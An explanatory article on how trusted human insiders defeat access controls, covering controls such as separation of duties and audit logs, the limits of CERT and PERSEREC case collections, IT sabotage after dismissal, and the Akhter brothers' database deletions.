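# How trusted insiders defeat access controls, and which controls have caught them

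## What an insider is and what access controls can do

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or premises. Every organisation has to grant such access to get work done, and some of the people who receive it go on to steal, spy, leak information or cause damage. An access control is any rule or mechanism that decides who may enter, read, change or run something, such as the lock on a server room or a setting that lets only the finance office open the payroll. Access controls are good at keeping strangers out but do much less to stop insiders, who already have access.

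Official definitions differ on who counts as an insider and whether accidents are included. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, count anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets, and they include accidents as well as malice. (Their guide comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected more than 3,000 insider cases.) *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who only have knowledge of an organisation's resources, such as someone who knows its pricing. The Department of Homeland Security's *Combating the Insider Threat* (2014) limited the term to people who intentionally misuse their access. Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment, since an employee who mistypes an email address is not trying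 to get past access controls.

### Five kinds of insider act

Carnegie Mellon University (2006) defined computer sabotage as acting with intent to harm a particular person, the organisation, or its data, systems or daily business. A saboteur needs the power to change or delete data or switch off systems, so the typical offender has a technical job. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* names system administrators, database administrators and programmers, and gives revenge as the usual motive.

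Fraud is deception for gain. It requires the ability to create or change a record, such as a payment, a bill or a licence, and quite junior staff can do that. In the 2006 material, the typical fraudster was a current employee in a non-technical job.

Theft of information means taking confidential or proprietary material, which a person can do just by reading and copying it. An extract on InformIT from a book by CERT's researchers reports that very few people who stole intellectual property, such as product designs, sold it, although the researchers had expected them to. Most wanted it for a new job, a competing business of their own, or a foreign government or organisation. Thieves who take customer records do sometimes sell them.

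CISA defines espionage as covert spying to obtain confidential information for military, political, strategic or financial advantage. The insider gathers secrets for somebody outside, usually a foreign state. Unauthorised disclosure is the release of information to people with no right to it, often the press or the public, and the person responsible need not be working for anyone. The best-known example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The glossary of the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists disclosure and espionage as separate harms in its entry for *insider threat*.

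Theft, espionage and disclosure look alike on a computer because in each case somebody opens a file and copies it. They differ in where the copy goes next. Sabotage and fraud require changing something, which at least gives a reviewer an altered record to find. The types also overlap. The 2006 material counted 54 cases of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of theft among 116 cases, so some cases were of more than one type.

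The distinction between reading and changing also applies to AI. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), it now warns that insiders with privileged access could corrupt the data a model learns from or alter the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Both are forms of sabotage. The guide also warns of staff exposing sensitive information through AI tools their employer has not approved, which they can do without permission to change anything.

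### One request, step by step

An accounts clerk at an invented firm wants to pay an £8,000 invoice for packaging. She enters her password and a code from her phone, and the accounts system compares them with its records. This is authentication, the check on who is asking. The system then checks whether her user account may create a payment of that size from the chosen bank account, which is authorisation. The payment goes through, and the system logs her account name, the time, the amount and the payee.

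*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes access control as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard admits a visitor only if something the guard knows matches something the visitor has. The paper also calls for complete mediation, which means the guard must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when people are tempted to skip the check.

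Now suppose that the packaging company does not exist and the bank account belongs to the clerk's cousin. The password is still correct, her permission is still real, the money still moves, and the log entry is still accurate in every field. These steps check that the user account is hers and has authority to make the payment, and they record what it did, but none of them tests her intent. Guards with better memories or stricter matching would not help, because intent is not among the things they compare.

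Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer is that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system". By "unauthorised" they meant contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, but a computer has only a crude version of those wishes, a list of permissions. Their glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed. For example, the clerk might have to attach a signed delivery note. She could forge one, but she would have to lie to somebody and leave a forged document behind.

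### Five controls on one payment

Privileged access is access beyond an ordinary user's, such as a system administrator's power to change accounts, settings and logs. The clerk has none. The firm's administrator can create users, raise payment limits and reset passwords. He has no permission to pay anybody, but he can grant it to himself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file. Answering that means checking whether O'Hara is on the list for that file, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on. An administrator can nearly always make the change at some level, so a list of permissions understates what privileged staff can do.

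Least privilege means giving each person only the access their present task requires. A clerk may enter payments from the purchasing account but cannot access payroll or add a supplier. An administrator reads his email from an ordinary account and uses his administrator account only for work that needs it. Gardner and colleagues mention thefts of intellectual property by salespeople who had access, for no good reason, to strategic products still under development. Least privilege would have removed that opportunity, but it would not have stopped a designer on the same product from stealing the files, because the designer needed access to them.

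Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person performs all of its steps. In the invented firm, one employee approves new suppliers, the clerk enters invoices, and a third person checks the invoices against the bank statement. The clerk can now get the fictitious packaging company paid only if a colleague helps or makes a mistake. Gardner and colleagues describe a case without this separation, in which an executive director controlled both the bank accounts and the accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, changed the payee names in the records to those of regular vendors, and altered the bank statements to match his fake invoices. A court ordered him to repay $400,000 and sentenced him to more than two years in prison. The altered statements would not have hidden the fraud if someone else had received the originals directly from the bank.

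The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in, or approve, the same sensitive action. Unlike separation of duties, which divides the steps between the clerk and her colleagues, it adds a second person to the clerk's own step. At the firm, a manager must approve any payment over £5,000, and any change the administrator makes to that limit, before it goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of a bank safe-deposit box and the firing of a nuclear weapon, and explained that once different people hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". The protection depends heavily on the second person, and the definition in Gardner and colleagues requires people capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A manager who approves forty payments every Friday without opening an invoice formally complies with the rule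 but adds very little protection.

An audit log records who did what on a system and when. It is useful only if it is complete, protected and read. The firm's log should show that the clerk entered the payment, that the manager approved it, and that the administrator had raised her limit two days before. If the administrator can edit the log, the record of that change may be missing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for government and other systems, therefore recommends that the people who run access controls not also run the audit functions. Its options for protecting logs include storage that nobody can overwrite, storage on a physically separate system, and a two-person rule for the logs themselves. These measures preserve the evidence but do not ensure that anyone reads it.

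These controls have drawbacks. Small organisations may not have enough staff to divide the work, as Gardner and colleagues concede, and finely divided permissions can get in the way of the business. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of waiting for two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Staff can easily get round a separation of duties that exists only as policy, though organisations may be tempted to leave the software unchanged to save trouble.

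### Prevention, detection, deterrence and damage limitation

A control prevents an act when it stops it from happening, as when the system refuses to let the clerk add a supplier. It detects when it shows somebody that something has gone wrong, as the check of the bank statement does. User activity monitoring software, which records and analyses what individual users do on an organisation's systems, is also meant to detect. Identification, or finding out who did it, is a further step, and an organisation can detect a problem without identifying who caused it. The firm may learn that £8,000 has gone astray and still not know which of four people sharing a login sent it.

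Deterrence discourages insiders before they attempt anything. Gardner and colleagues define deterrence theory as the idea that people obey rules because they fear getting caught and punished. A log therefore deters staff only if they believe somebody reads it. Gardner and colleagues also argue that staff are less likely to attempt something malicious if they would first have to involve a colleague, so requiring the manager's approval may deter the clerk even when the manager is not paying attention.

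Damage limitation keeps the insider acts that succeed small or reversible. It is needed because, as Gardner and colleagues write, "not all insiders can be stopped". Examples include a cap on the clerk's daily payments and backups of the accounts, ideally with different people making and restoring them. Speed also matters, and Security Today reports that research cited by CISA put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days.

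Detection is a better substitute for prevention when the harm can be undone. Saltzer and Schroeder described an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can break into the cabinet, but the damage will alert the next user. If the cabinet held a battle plan, the army can draw up another. Detection can also be enough for a database with a good backup, and sometimes for a payment that the bank can recall. It works badly for an informant's name, which nobody can make secret again. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of relying on detection in computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record of it.

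### Three ways past a control

The simplest way for an insider to defeat access controls is to use valid permission for a wrong purpose. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI's *Insider Threat Study* (2008) opens with a customer service representative at a government agency who had limited authority to cancel bills for legitimate reasons. Over 18 months, the representative and two colleagues reduced or canceled the bills of certain property and business owners in return for fees. Stricter checks of identity or permission would not have stopped this, because the representative was authorized to cancel bills. A second person checking the reason for each cancellation might have helped, or a reviewer noticing whose bills were repeatedly canceled.

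Even when somebody notices the signs, they may misread them. Gardner and colleagues describe a senior financial analyst who came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records, which he had permission to read, to a portable drive. Over two years he took more than two million records, which he and an accomplice sold in batches of 20,000 for $500 a batch. His employer knew about the odd hours but thought he was just working hard. It also had a policy against portable drives and had disabled them on nearly all its computers, but he found the one it had missed.

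Insiders can also use access that should have ended. The access controls work as designed, but the permissions they enforce are out of date. The obvious case is a former employee whose account still works, but people who change jobs within an organisation are also a problem. Gardner and colleagues find that employers often grant the access a new post requires without removing what went with the old one, a build-up they call privilege creep. Suppose the clerk moves to purchasing, where she approves new suppliers, but can still enter payments. She can now perform both steps, so the firm has lost its separation of duties without anyone deciding to drop it. The remedy is mostly administrative. NIST asks organisations to notify account managers when people leave or transfer, disable accounts that no longer belong to anyone, and change a shared account's password whenever someone leaves the group.

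An insider can also use another person's authority. Password authentication checks whether the password is correct, not who typed it, so anyone who logs in as a colleague gets that colleague's permissions. Shared accounts are worse because the log records only an account that several people use. NIST warns of the lack of accountability and suggests that organisations may wish to prohibit them. An insider can also get an authorised person to act for them, without using that person's password. For example, a manager may approve a clerk's payment because he has worked with her for ten years and has never had reason to doubt an invoice.

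If the manager knows what he is approving, he and the clerk are colluding. Collusion means that two or more people, at least one of them an insider, knowingly work together to misuse access. Separation of duties and the two-person rule both rely on collusion being rare. NIST suggests rotating who approves for whom, so that the clerk cannot count on getting the same manager each time.

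## How insider cases are collected and what the records can show

Researchers study insiders mainly by collecting past cases and looking for what they have in common. They rely heavily on two American collections. The US Secret Service and CERT began one in 2001, on misuse of computer systems, and a Defense Department research centre keeps the other, on Americans who spied. Almost everyone in these collections was caught, which limits what an employer can learn from percentages drawn from them.

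### The Insider Threat Study

The Secret Service and CERT looked for incidents that occurred between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider had deliberately misused access to a computer system. They included only incidents in the United States, at organisations in critical infrastructure sectors such as banking, energy or government. The researchers searched news and court databases and reviewed computer fraud cases that the Secret Service had investigated.

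The researchers then traced each incident backward, from the first harm to when the insider first had the idea, looking for what the insider had said and done along the way. They read investigative reports, court records and news articles, and interviewed investigators and people from the organisations. They used these sources to answer several hundred questions about each case, such as how the insider planned the act, how the organisation detected it and what damage it did.

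The first report, in August 2004, covered 23 incidents in banking and finance. The second, in May 2005, covered 49 acts of sabotage across all the sectors. For that report, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecuting agencies, as well as one of the saboteurs.

Even so, they could not answer every question for every case. They calculated each percentage from the cases that had an answer, and added a footnote when more than a tenth of the answers were missing. For example, they knew whether 42 of the 49 saboteurs had a disciplinary record, and 13 of those 42 (31%) did. The true figure for all 49 could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other seven had a record, to 41%, if all seven did.

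### From 150 cases to more than 3,000

The Secret Service supplied the first 150 case files, and CERT has been adding to them ever since. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2011), which houses CERT, put the total at over 400. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* reported more than 700 cases in its fourth edition (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012), more than 1,000 in its fifth (Collins, Theis and colleagues, 2016), more than 1,500 in its sixth (Software Engineering Institute, 2018) and over 3,000 in its seventh (Gardner and colleagues, 2021).

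This growth is a poor guide to how common insider crime is, because the total depends on how many cases CERT's staff have time to collect and on what they count. By 2018, for instance, they had widened their definition to include accidents and had begun to add workplace violence.

Gardner and colleagues describe the repository as cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. That rule keeps out rumours and unproven accusations, but not every file CERT has held can have met it. Prosecutors never charged 10% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study, and the sixth edition mentions more than 150 accidental incidents, none of which went through a court. According to CERT's *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to its book, a US court had found the insider guilty in each of more than 700 cases. Silowash and colleagues had a similar total, but after setting aside espionage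 and accidents they analysed only 371 cases in which the proceedings had ended in a guilty finding. The rule probably describes the cases behind CERT's statistics better than the whole repository. Where Gardner and colleagues give the number of incidents behind a chart, it is between 1,179 and 1,515, or about half of the repository at most.

### A database of American spies

CERT's statistics usually leave out espionage involving classified information, which the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) tracks in a separate database. The Defense Department founded the centre in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the 209 Americans then in the database. Earlier PERSEREC reports covered 117 in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. Some of the 36 people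 added after 2008 had spied long before they came to light, so the count for recent years will probably rise too.

PERSEREC includes people who were never convicted if there is clear evidence that they committed espionage. Some defected or died before trial, and others were given immunity or allowed to retire by the government. It also includes spies who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, such as mishandling classified documents. This makes sense because prosecutors often accept such pleas in exchange for information or to keep secrets out of open court, and a rule requiring an espionage conviction would leave those cases out.

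The researchers worked mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published material, and used a detailed codebook to turn it into data. They also looked for missing facts in classified investigative files. They still do not know the education level of 27 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989.

The size of a database like this depends heavily on its definitions. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) counted every spy he could identify who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for a total of 1,485. Herbig, who counted only Americans, found 67 over roughly the same period.

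Prosecution policy also affects which cases are recorded as espionage. In Herbig's data, 95% of spies who began in the 1980s committed classic espionage (passing national security secrets to a foreign government), compared with 78% of those who began later. Herbig attributes the fall to the authorities increasingly treating leaks, export violations and some other offences as espionage.

The totals of 209 and 3,000 appear to be the latest that PERSEREC and CERT have published. Small Wars Journal reposted Herbig's 2017 report in September 2025 with no new cases.

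### Who is missing

In the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), CERT acknowledges that its cases were all detected, so its statistics leave out insiders who escaped detection. Herbig likewise has no doubt that more American spies remain undiscovered.

One application developer would have been left out of the 2005 study if he had stopped after his first attack. He lost his job just before Christmas, and three weeks later he defaced his former employer's website and emailed its customers their own passwords. The company knew about the attack, but its investigation failed to identify him. A month and a half later he attacked again and changed 4,000 pricing records, and this time investigators identified him.

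Many known cases are missing too, because employers do not report them. The damage may be too small to prosecute or the evidence too weak, or the company may fear bad publicity. In the 2005 study, 96% of the incidents led to a report to law enforcement and the other 4% to a civil lawsuit. Those figures do not show how often employers in general take legal action, because the researchers found their cases through news reports, courts and the Secret Service, and an incident that a company handled quietly had little chance of being included. The records also leave out employees whose managers resolved a problem before it caused any harm.

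Missing cases distort the percentages if some kinds of insider are easier to catch than others. Suppose 100 employees commit sabotage. Fifty are openly angry at work, and investigators catch 60% of them because colleagues can name an obvious suspect. The other 50 are discreet, and investigators catch 10%. The records will then contain 30 angry saboteurs and 5 discreet ones, so 86% of recorded saboteurs will be angry, compared with 50% of all saboteurs. More data would not correct this, because 10,000 saboteurs at the same catch rates would produce 3,500 recorded cases, and 86% would still be angry.

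The size of the error depends on how much more likely the angry saboteurs are to be caught. In the example they are six times as likely, which turns true odds of 1 to 1 into recorded odds of 6 to 1. Dividing the recorded odds by this ratio gives the true odds. In the 2005 study, others had seen 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. If disgruntled saboteurs were three times as likely as the rest to end up in the study, the true odds would be about 0.44 to 1, or 31%. If they were equally likely, 57% would be right. Nobody knows the real ratio, because measuring it would require counting the saboteurs who got away.

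### No innocent staff to compare

The collections also lack a comparison group. In the 2005 study, 80% of the saboteurs had attracted attention beforehand for things like lateness, arguments with colleagues or poor work. The researchers did not study how many harmless employees behave the same way, so the study can't show whether these signs would help a manager pick out a saboteur. It also reports that 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, but gives no figure for colleagues in the same jobs who did no harm.

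Of Herbig's 209 spies, 18, or 9%, were women. Herbig points out that men hold about four times as many of the government and military jobs that give access to secrets. If access were all that mattered, about 42 of the 209 would have been women. Unequal access therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, although this comparison is rough because the four-to-one ratio has probably changed since 1947.

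Surveys of companies can have the same weakness. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, the Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey put the average annual cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million per organisation. All 354 organisations surveyed had suffered at least one material incident in the past year, so the figure leaves out organisations that had none and is not an average for organisations in general.

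### Why the counts of angry insiders disagree

CERT's later figures for disgruntlement are far lower than those of the 2005 study. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), 51 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of disgruntlement. Gardner and colleagues record "disgruntled" in 57 incidents, making it the second most common concerning behaviour on their list, after going to work for a competitor. The 80% figure covers any worrying behaviour, so it would be unfair to compare it with these figures. The closest match is the 57% of saboteurs whom others saw as disgruntled, which is twelve times the 2019 figure.

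Some of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. The 2005 study covered only sabotage, where revenge is the usual motive, while the 2019 figures also cover fraud, theft of intellectual property and misuse. Of the 51 disgruntled insiders, 34 were saboteurs. If the mix explained all of the difference, those 34 would be 57% of the saboteurs in the 2019 data, which would mean there were only about 60. That seems too few, because Gardner and colleagues list 135 incidents of sabotage in which the insider modified critical data, although they used a later version of the repository.

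The two studies also seem to have calculated their percentages differently. The 2019 percentages imply a total of about 1,100 insiders, roughly everyone in the data, so an insider whose file contained nothing about mood counted as not disgruntled. The 2005 researchers would have left that person out.

The depth of the sources probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the 2005 study, 57% of the 49 saboteurs, or about 28 people, were disgruntled. By 2018 the repository had grown tenfold from the original 150 cases, yet the 2019 data contained only 34 disgruntled saboteurs. Some of the original 28 may have dropped out, since the 2019 figures exclude cases that were dismissed or settled, but the increase is still tiny. It is more likely that the people coding the later cases had less to read than that saboteurs had almost stopped being angry. Carnegie Mellon University lists court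 documents, Justice Department press releases and the media as sources for the cases. An interviewer can ask what somebody was like to work with, but a press release about a guilty plea is unlikely to mention it. Silowash and colleagues thank a librarian for obtaining the richest source materials available for more than 100 of the 700 cases they had by then.

Interviews can also push the figure up, because colleagues may remember a saboteur as more bitter than he seemed before the attack. Researchers could measure how much the sources matter by coding the same cases twice, once from press releases and once from full investigative files. Until then, 4.6% is best read as a minimum for the cases CERT collected, and 57% as a figure for a small number of saboteurs whom the authorities caught and researchers studied closely.

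### What the records can still establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. In an example from the Software Engineering Institute's supply chain material, an employer disabled a subcontractor's access to the employer's premises after a dispute, but he could still enter the energy facility where he worked. He went in and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids. However rare such cases are, this one shows that a client needs to know when a contractor's employer has withdrawn access. A detailed file also lets a researcher work out the order of events and identify the missing control.

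The totals are useful as minimums. At least 209 Americans had committed or attempted espionage or a related offence by 2015, on PERSEREC's definition. Comparisons between types of crime can also be informative if the same bias affects both types, but it may not. For example, two-thirds of the disgruntled insiders in the 2019 data were saboteurs, which fits the idea that anger leads to sabotage more often than to fraud. But prosecutors also have more reason to mention a grudge in a sabotage case, where there may be no financial motive.

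The records are much weaker evidence that a control works. In the sixth edition of the guide, CERT claims that its recommended practices would have prevented or detected the attacks in its collection if the victims had followed them. That is plausible for many individual cases, but the collection cannot be used to test it because it leaves out organisations that had no incident, whether or not they followed the practices. Silowash and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2012 that widely accepted practices could have prevented many of the attacks.

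According to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, CERT has developed a standard format that organisations can use to record their insider cases, remove identifying details and share them. This could fill some of the gaps in the records by adding incidents that companies never took to court, but it would still miss incidents they didn't detect.

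## Sabotage by technical staff and the access they kept

The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI studied 49 saboteurs in 2005 and found that 59% were former employees or contractors of the organisation they attacked. Employers had fired 48% of these former staff and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned.

Of the 49, 86% held technical posts. System administrators were the largest group, at 38%, followed by programmers at 21%. These shares would probably be lower in a wider sample, because the study covered only harm done through computer systems, and 63% of the victims were information and telecommunications organisations, which employ many technical people.

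In 92% of the cases, a particular event or series of events set off the attack. The most common was the end of the insider's job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. In one case a company told its graphic artist, who had also built its website, that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he logged in remotely and defaced the site.

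The trigger can also come after the insider has left. A database expert complained to human resources that male colleagues were making sexual remarks and overriding her technical decisions, but nobody acted. Her reviews worsened, and she was demoted, then suspended, and finally resigned. Two months into her next job, she learned that her old employer had forwarded only the bad reviews. She used an account shared by several database administrators to delete crucial data. The backups were faulty, so 115 employees spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering the data. Her old employer could have changed the shared password when she resigned, even though it could not have predicted the trigger.

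### Why disabling an account was often not enough

Employers had given 57% of the saboteurs administrator access at hiring, and another 33% some other privileged access. By the time of the attack, only 43% had any authorised access. In another 26% of cases, the insider had left but the employer had never disabled their access. In the remaining 31%, the employer had disabled it, but the insider got in anyway.

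Of the 57 saboteurs without authorised access, 31 attacked after their employer had supposedly shut them out. This happens because employers think of access as belonging to a person, while computer systems tie it to accounts and passwords. An administrator might have his own account, the passwords to a shared account and a colleague's account, and a spare account he created secretly. If the employer disables only the account in his name, he still has three ways in.

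Organisations often failed to change the passwords to shared accounts when an employee left. U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI found this in 65% of the cases where they had information on shared passwords, though there were only 26 such cases. One organisation fired a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot to block his remote access through the firewall or change the password for "root", the account with full control of the system. He logged in after business hours and put the system out of action for three days.

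A third of the saboteurs used another person's username and password, and this still happens. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network in retaliation*, Maxwell Schultz, a contractor in Ohio, used another employee's account to attack the company that had dismissed him. He caused more than $860,000 in losses and was sentenced to 24 months in prison.

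Another 20% of the saboteurs used accounts they had created without permission. One insider secretly set up remote access accounts in the names of his supervisor and two senior executives. After he lost his job, he logged in through them unnoticed for two weeks before he attacked. A reviewer reading a list of accounts might have seen nothing odd, since all three people worked there. Asking each of them to confirm their account would have exposed the fake ones, and the researchers recommend that audits include this step.

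Remote access made all of these gaps more dangerous because a former employee did not have to enter the building. Insiders carried out 56% of the attacks entirely from outside and another 8% partly from outside.

Insiders probably also used other accounts to hide who they were, since 43% had authorised access but only 30% attacked under their own usernames. Changing shared passwords therefore helps protect against current staff too, especially if the employer replaces shared accounts with ones traceable to one person.

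### A model of how sabotage develops

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) tried to explain how an employee's grievance leads to an attack. They used system dynamics, which describes a problem as a set of variables that influence one another, often in loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change, as when each person with flu infects others. In a balancing loop, a change causes effects that oppose it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

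The model begins with an administrator's expectations, such as keeping full control of a small company's network that he has run for years, storing personal files on it, or receiving a good bonus. Each time managers meet these expectations, he expects more. Then something disappoints him, such as a new supervisor who enforces the rules. The wider the gap between what he expects and what he gets, the more disgruntled he becomes.

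He may then start missing work or quarrelling with colleagues. To improve his behaviour, managers who notice may reprimand him, demote him or restrict his access. This works for some employees, which makes it a balancing loop. For others, the punishment is a further disappointment. They become more disgruntled and behave worse, and their managers punish them again.

Another loop can start when managers trust an employee and let monitoring lapse. They discover fewer warning signs, conclude that the risk is low and trust the employee even more. Moore and colleagues call this the trust trap. The loop can also run the other way, when managers notice something, lose trust in the employee, monitor more closely and are likely to find more. The modellers recommend this kind of targeted monitoring, with policies and legal advice in place beforehand, but warn that excessive monitoring can damage morale.

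Meanwhile, the disgruntled employee may prepare an attack by creating secret accounts or neglecting the backups. The modellers use the term "access path" for any route to a critical system, and they separate the paths an employer knows about from those it does not. Setting aside any new access that the employer grants, the numbers change as follows:

Change in unknown paths = paths acquired secretly + paths forgotten − paths discovered

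Change in known paths = paths discovered − paths forgotten − paths disabled

Suppose a firm has authorised six access paths for an administrator. Two are shared passwords, and the only manager who knew he had them resigns without leaving a record. The administrator also secretly creates an account, but an audit finds it. The firm now knows of five paths, which are the other four it authorised and the secret account. If it fires him and disables all five, he can still use the two shared passwords. He acquired them legitimately, so poor records can leave an employer exposed even to staff who have never planned an attack.

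Access paths the employer doesn't know about also help an insider hide. The better hidden he is, the less likely the employer is to discover his preparations, and the bolder he may become about acquiring more paths. The modellers treat this as another reinforcing loop.

### Which parts of the model are data

Moore and colleagues built the model on 30 of the 49 sabotage cases, chosen because their files held enough information. All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, and 97% had experienced at least one stressful event, such as a reprimand or a divorce. In 87% of the cases, the employer had missed the insider's technical preparations. In 75%, the insider had created access paths that the employer did not know about, and in 93%, the insider had exploited weak access controls. These percentages come from the case files, though the researchers had to judge what qualified as an unmet expectation,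 for example. They also acknowledge that comparing cases this way cannot support confident claims about other insiders.

The causal links, including the claim that sanctions can make disgruntlement worse, are mostly the modellers' judgement. Employers usually punish people who are already behaving badly, so punishment would precede many attacks even if it caused none of them. To test the claim about sanctions, researchers would have to compare similar employees whose managers responded differently, including employees who never attacked. The case of the graphic artist suggests that a sanction can provoke an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a gentler response would have worked better.

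The role of personality is even harder to test. The modellers argue that "personal predispositions" explain why some employees attack while colleagues in the same conditions do not. All 30 saboteurs had such predispositions, but the category includes drug addiction, arrests, personality conflicts and poor hygiene, so many harmless employees would probably qualify too. The study had no comparison group to check this.

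The diagrams also show the direction of each influence but not its size. A manager can learn from them that a reprimand may backfire, but not how likely this is for a particular employee. The modellers' proposed remedies, such as clearer expectations and counselling for unhappy staff, are expert opinion. The case files rarely contained evidence of whether such measures worked, and the modellers admit they learned "much more about what organizations should not do than what they should". Their training material describes a fired administrator at a company called iAssemble, but both are fictional.

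The part about access paths is more reliable than the part about psychology, because an employer cannot deliberately disable a path it does not know exists, whatever the insider's motive.

### The Akhter brothers

In a recent case, the employer knew about an access path but failed to close it. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* identifies the company as Opexus. Both brothers had received prison sentences in 2015 for crimes that included conspiring to break into government computers.

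Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Its background checks covered only seven years, so they missed the 2015 convictions, although a search for either brother's name would have turned up news reports. The company has since extended its checks to ten years. A ten-year check would have caught both brothers when they were hired, but it would miss a mid-2015 conviction for someone applying now.

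The brothers were misusing their access before they lost their jobs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, on February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Sohaib got it by querying the commission's database, which Opexus maintained. Someone then used the password to get into the complainant's email.

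Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation learned of the brothers' criminal records and warned Opexus's head of information security, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). On February 18, Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m. Five minutes later he tried to get into the network and failed. His brother Muneeb still had access and told him so. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. Two minutes later he deleted a Department of Homeland Security production database. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of which held records of freedom of information requests or sensitive investigative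 files.

He also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. At 6:22, an hour and a half after his dismissal, he began copying about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive. Around February 21, a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' company laptops, which Opexus had evidently not recovered.

Accounts of the timing differ. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its announcement of Sohaib's conviction that the deletions took several hours. Claims Journal reports that investigators from Mandiant, a security firm hired by Opexus, found that Muneeb was already working in the databases during the meeting. If Mandiant is right, disabling his access as the meeting ended would have been too late, and Opexus needed to shut out both brothers before it began.

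Opexus told CyberScoop that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and that it had retrained its human resources staff. It also helped customers restore their data.

The case fits only part of the 2008 model. Dismissal was the trigger, as in many of the older cases, but the Justice Department describes no slow build-up of grievances and no secret account prepared for the attack. Muneeb used access that nobody had turned off, which puts him with the 26% in the 2005 study whose employers had never disabled their access.

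Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison, and the court initially scheduled his sentencing for September 9. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, but does not specify which brother it is for. Neither appears to have been sentenced by early December. The plea and the verdict support the prosecutors' account of the main events, but the minute-by-minute details are still allegations.

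### What a termination procedure must cover

Moore and colleagues advise employers to identify every access path and disable them all before telling an employee about the dismissal. They warn that an employer with poor records may find it too late to fire someone without fear of retaliation. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI recommend auditing accounts immediately before the termination and again afterwards to find anything the employer missed.

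Each item in the table below comes from a case in which an employer overlooked it. All the cases except the Akhter case are from the 2005 study.

| What to close or change | What happened when it stayed open |
|---|---|
| The person's own accounts | Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases after his dismissal. |
| Connections already open | A software engineer had logged in from home earlier in the week. His employer blocked new connections but not that one, and he used it to delete files, which cost over four hours of manufacturing. |
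| Passwords to shared accounts | A former employee changed the voice mail system so that some customers reached a pornographic telephone service. |
| Colleagues' passwords | A fired employee's team had shared passwords for testing. He logged in as his supervisor and altered clients' websites. |
| Entry to the building | A dismissed administrator's card no longer worked, but a colleague assumed it was faulty and let him in. He deleted 18 months of cancer research data. |
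| Temporary workers' access | A temporary administrator lost his job after sending an angry email about a rejected application. Nobody changed the administrator passwords, and he deleted accounts and cleared the security logs. |

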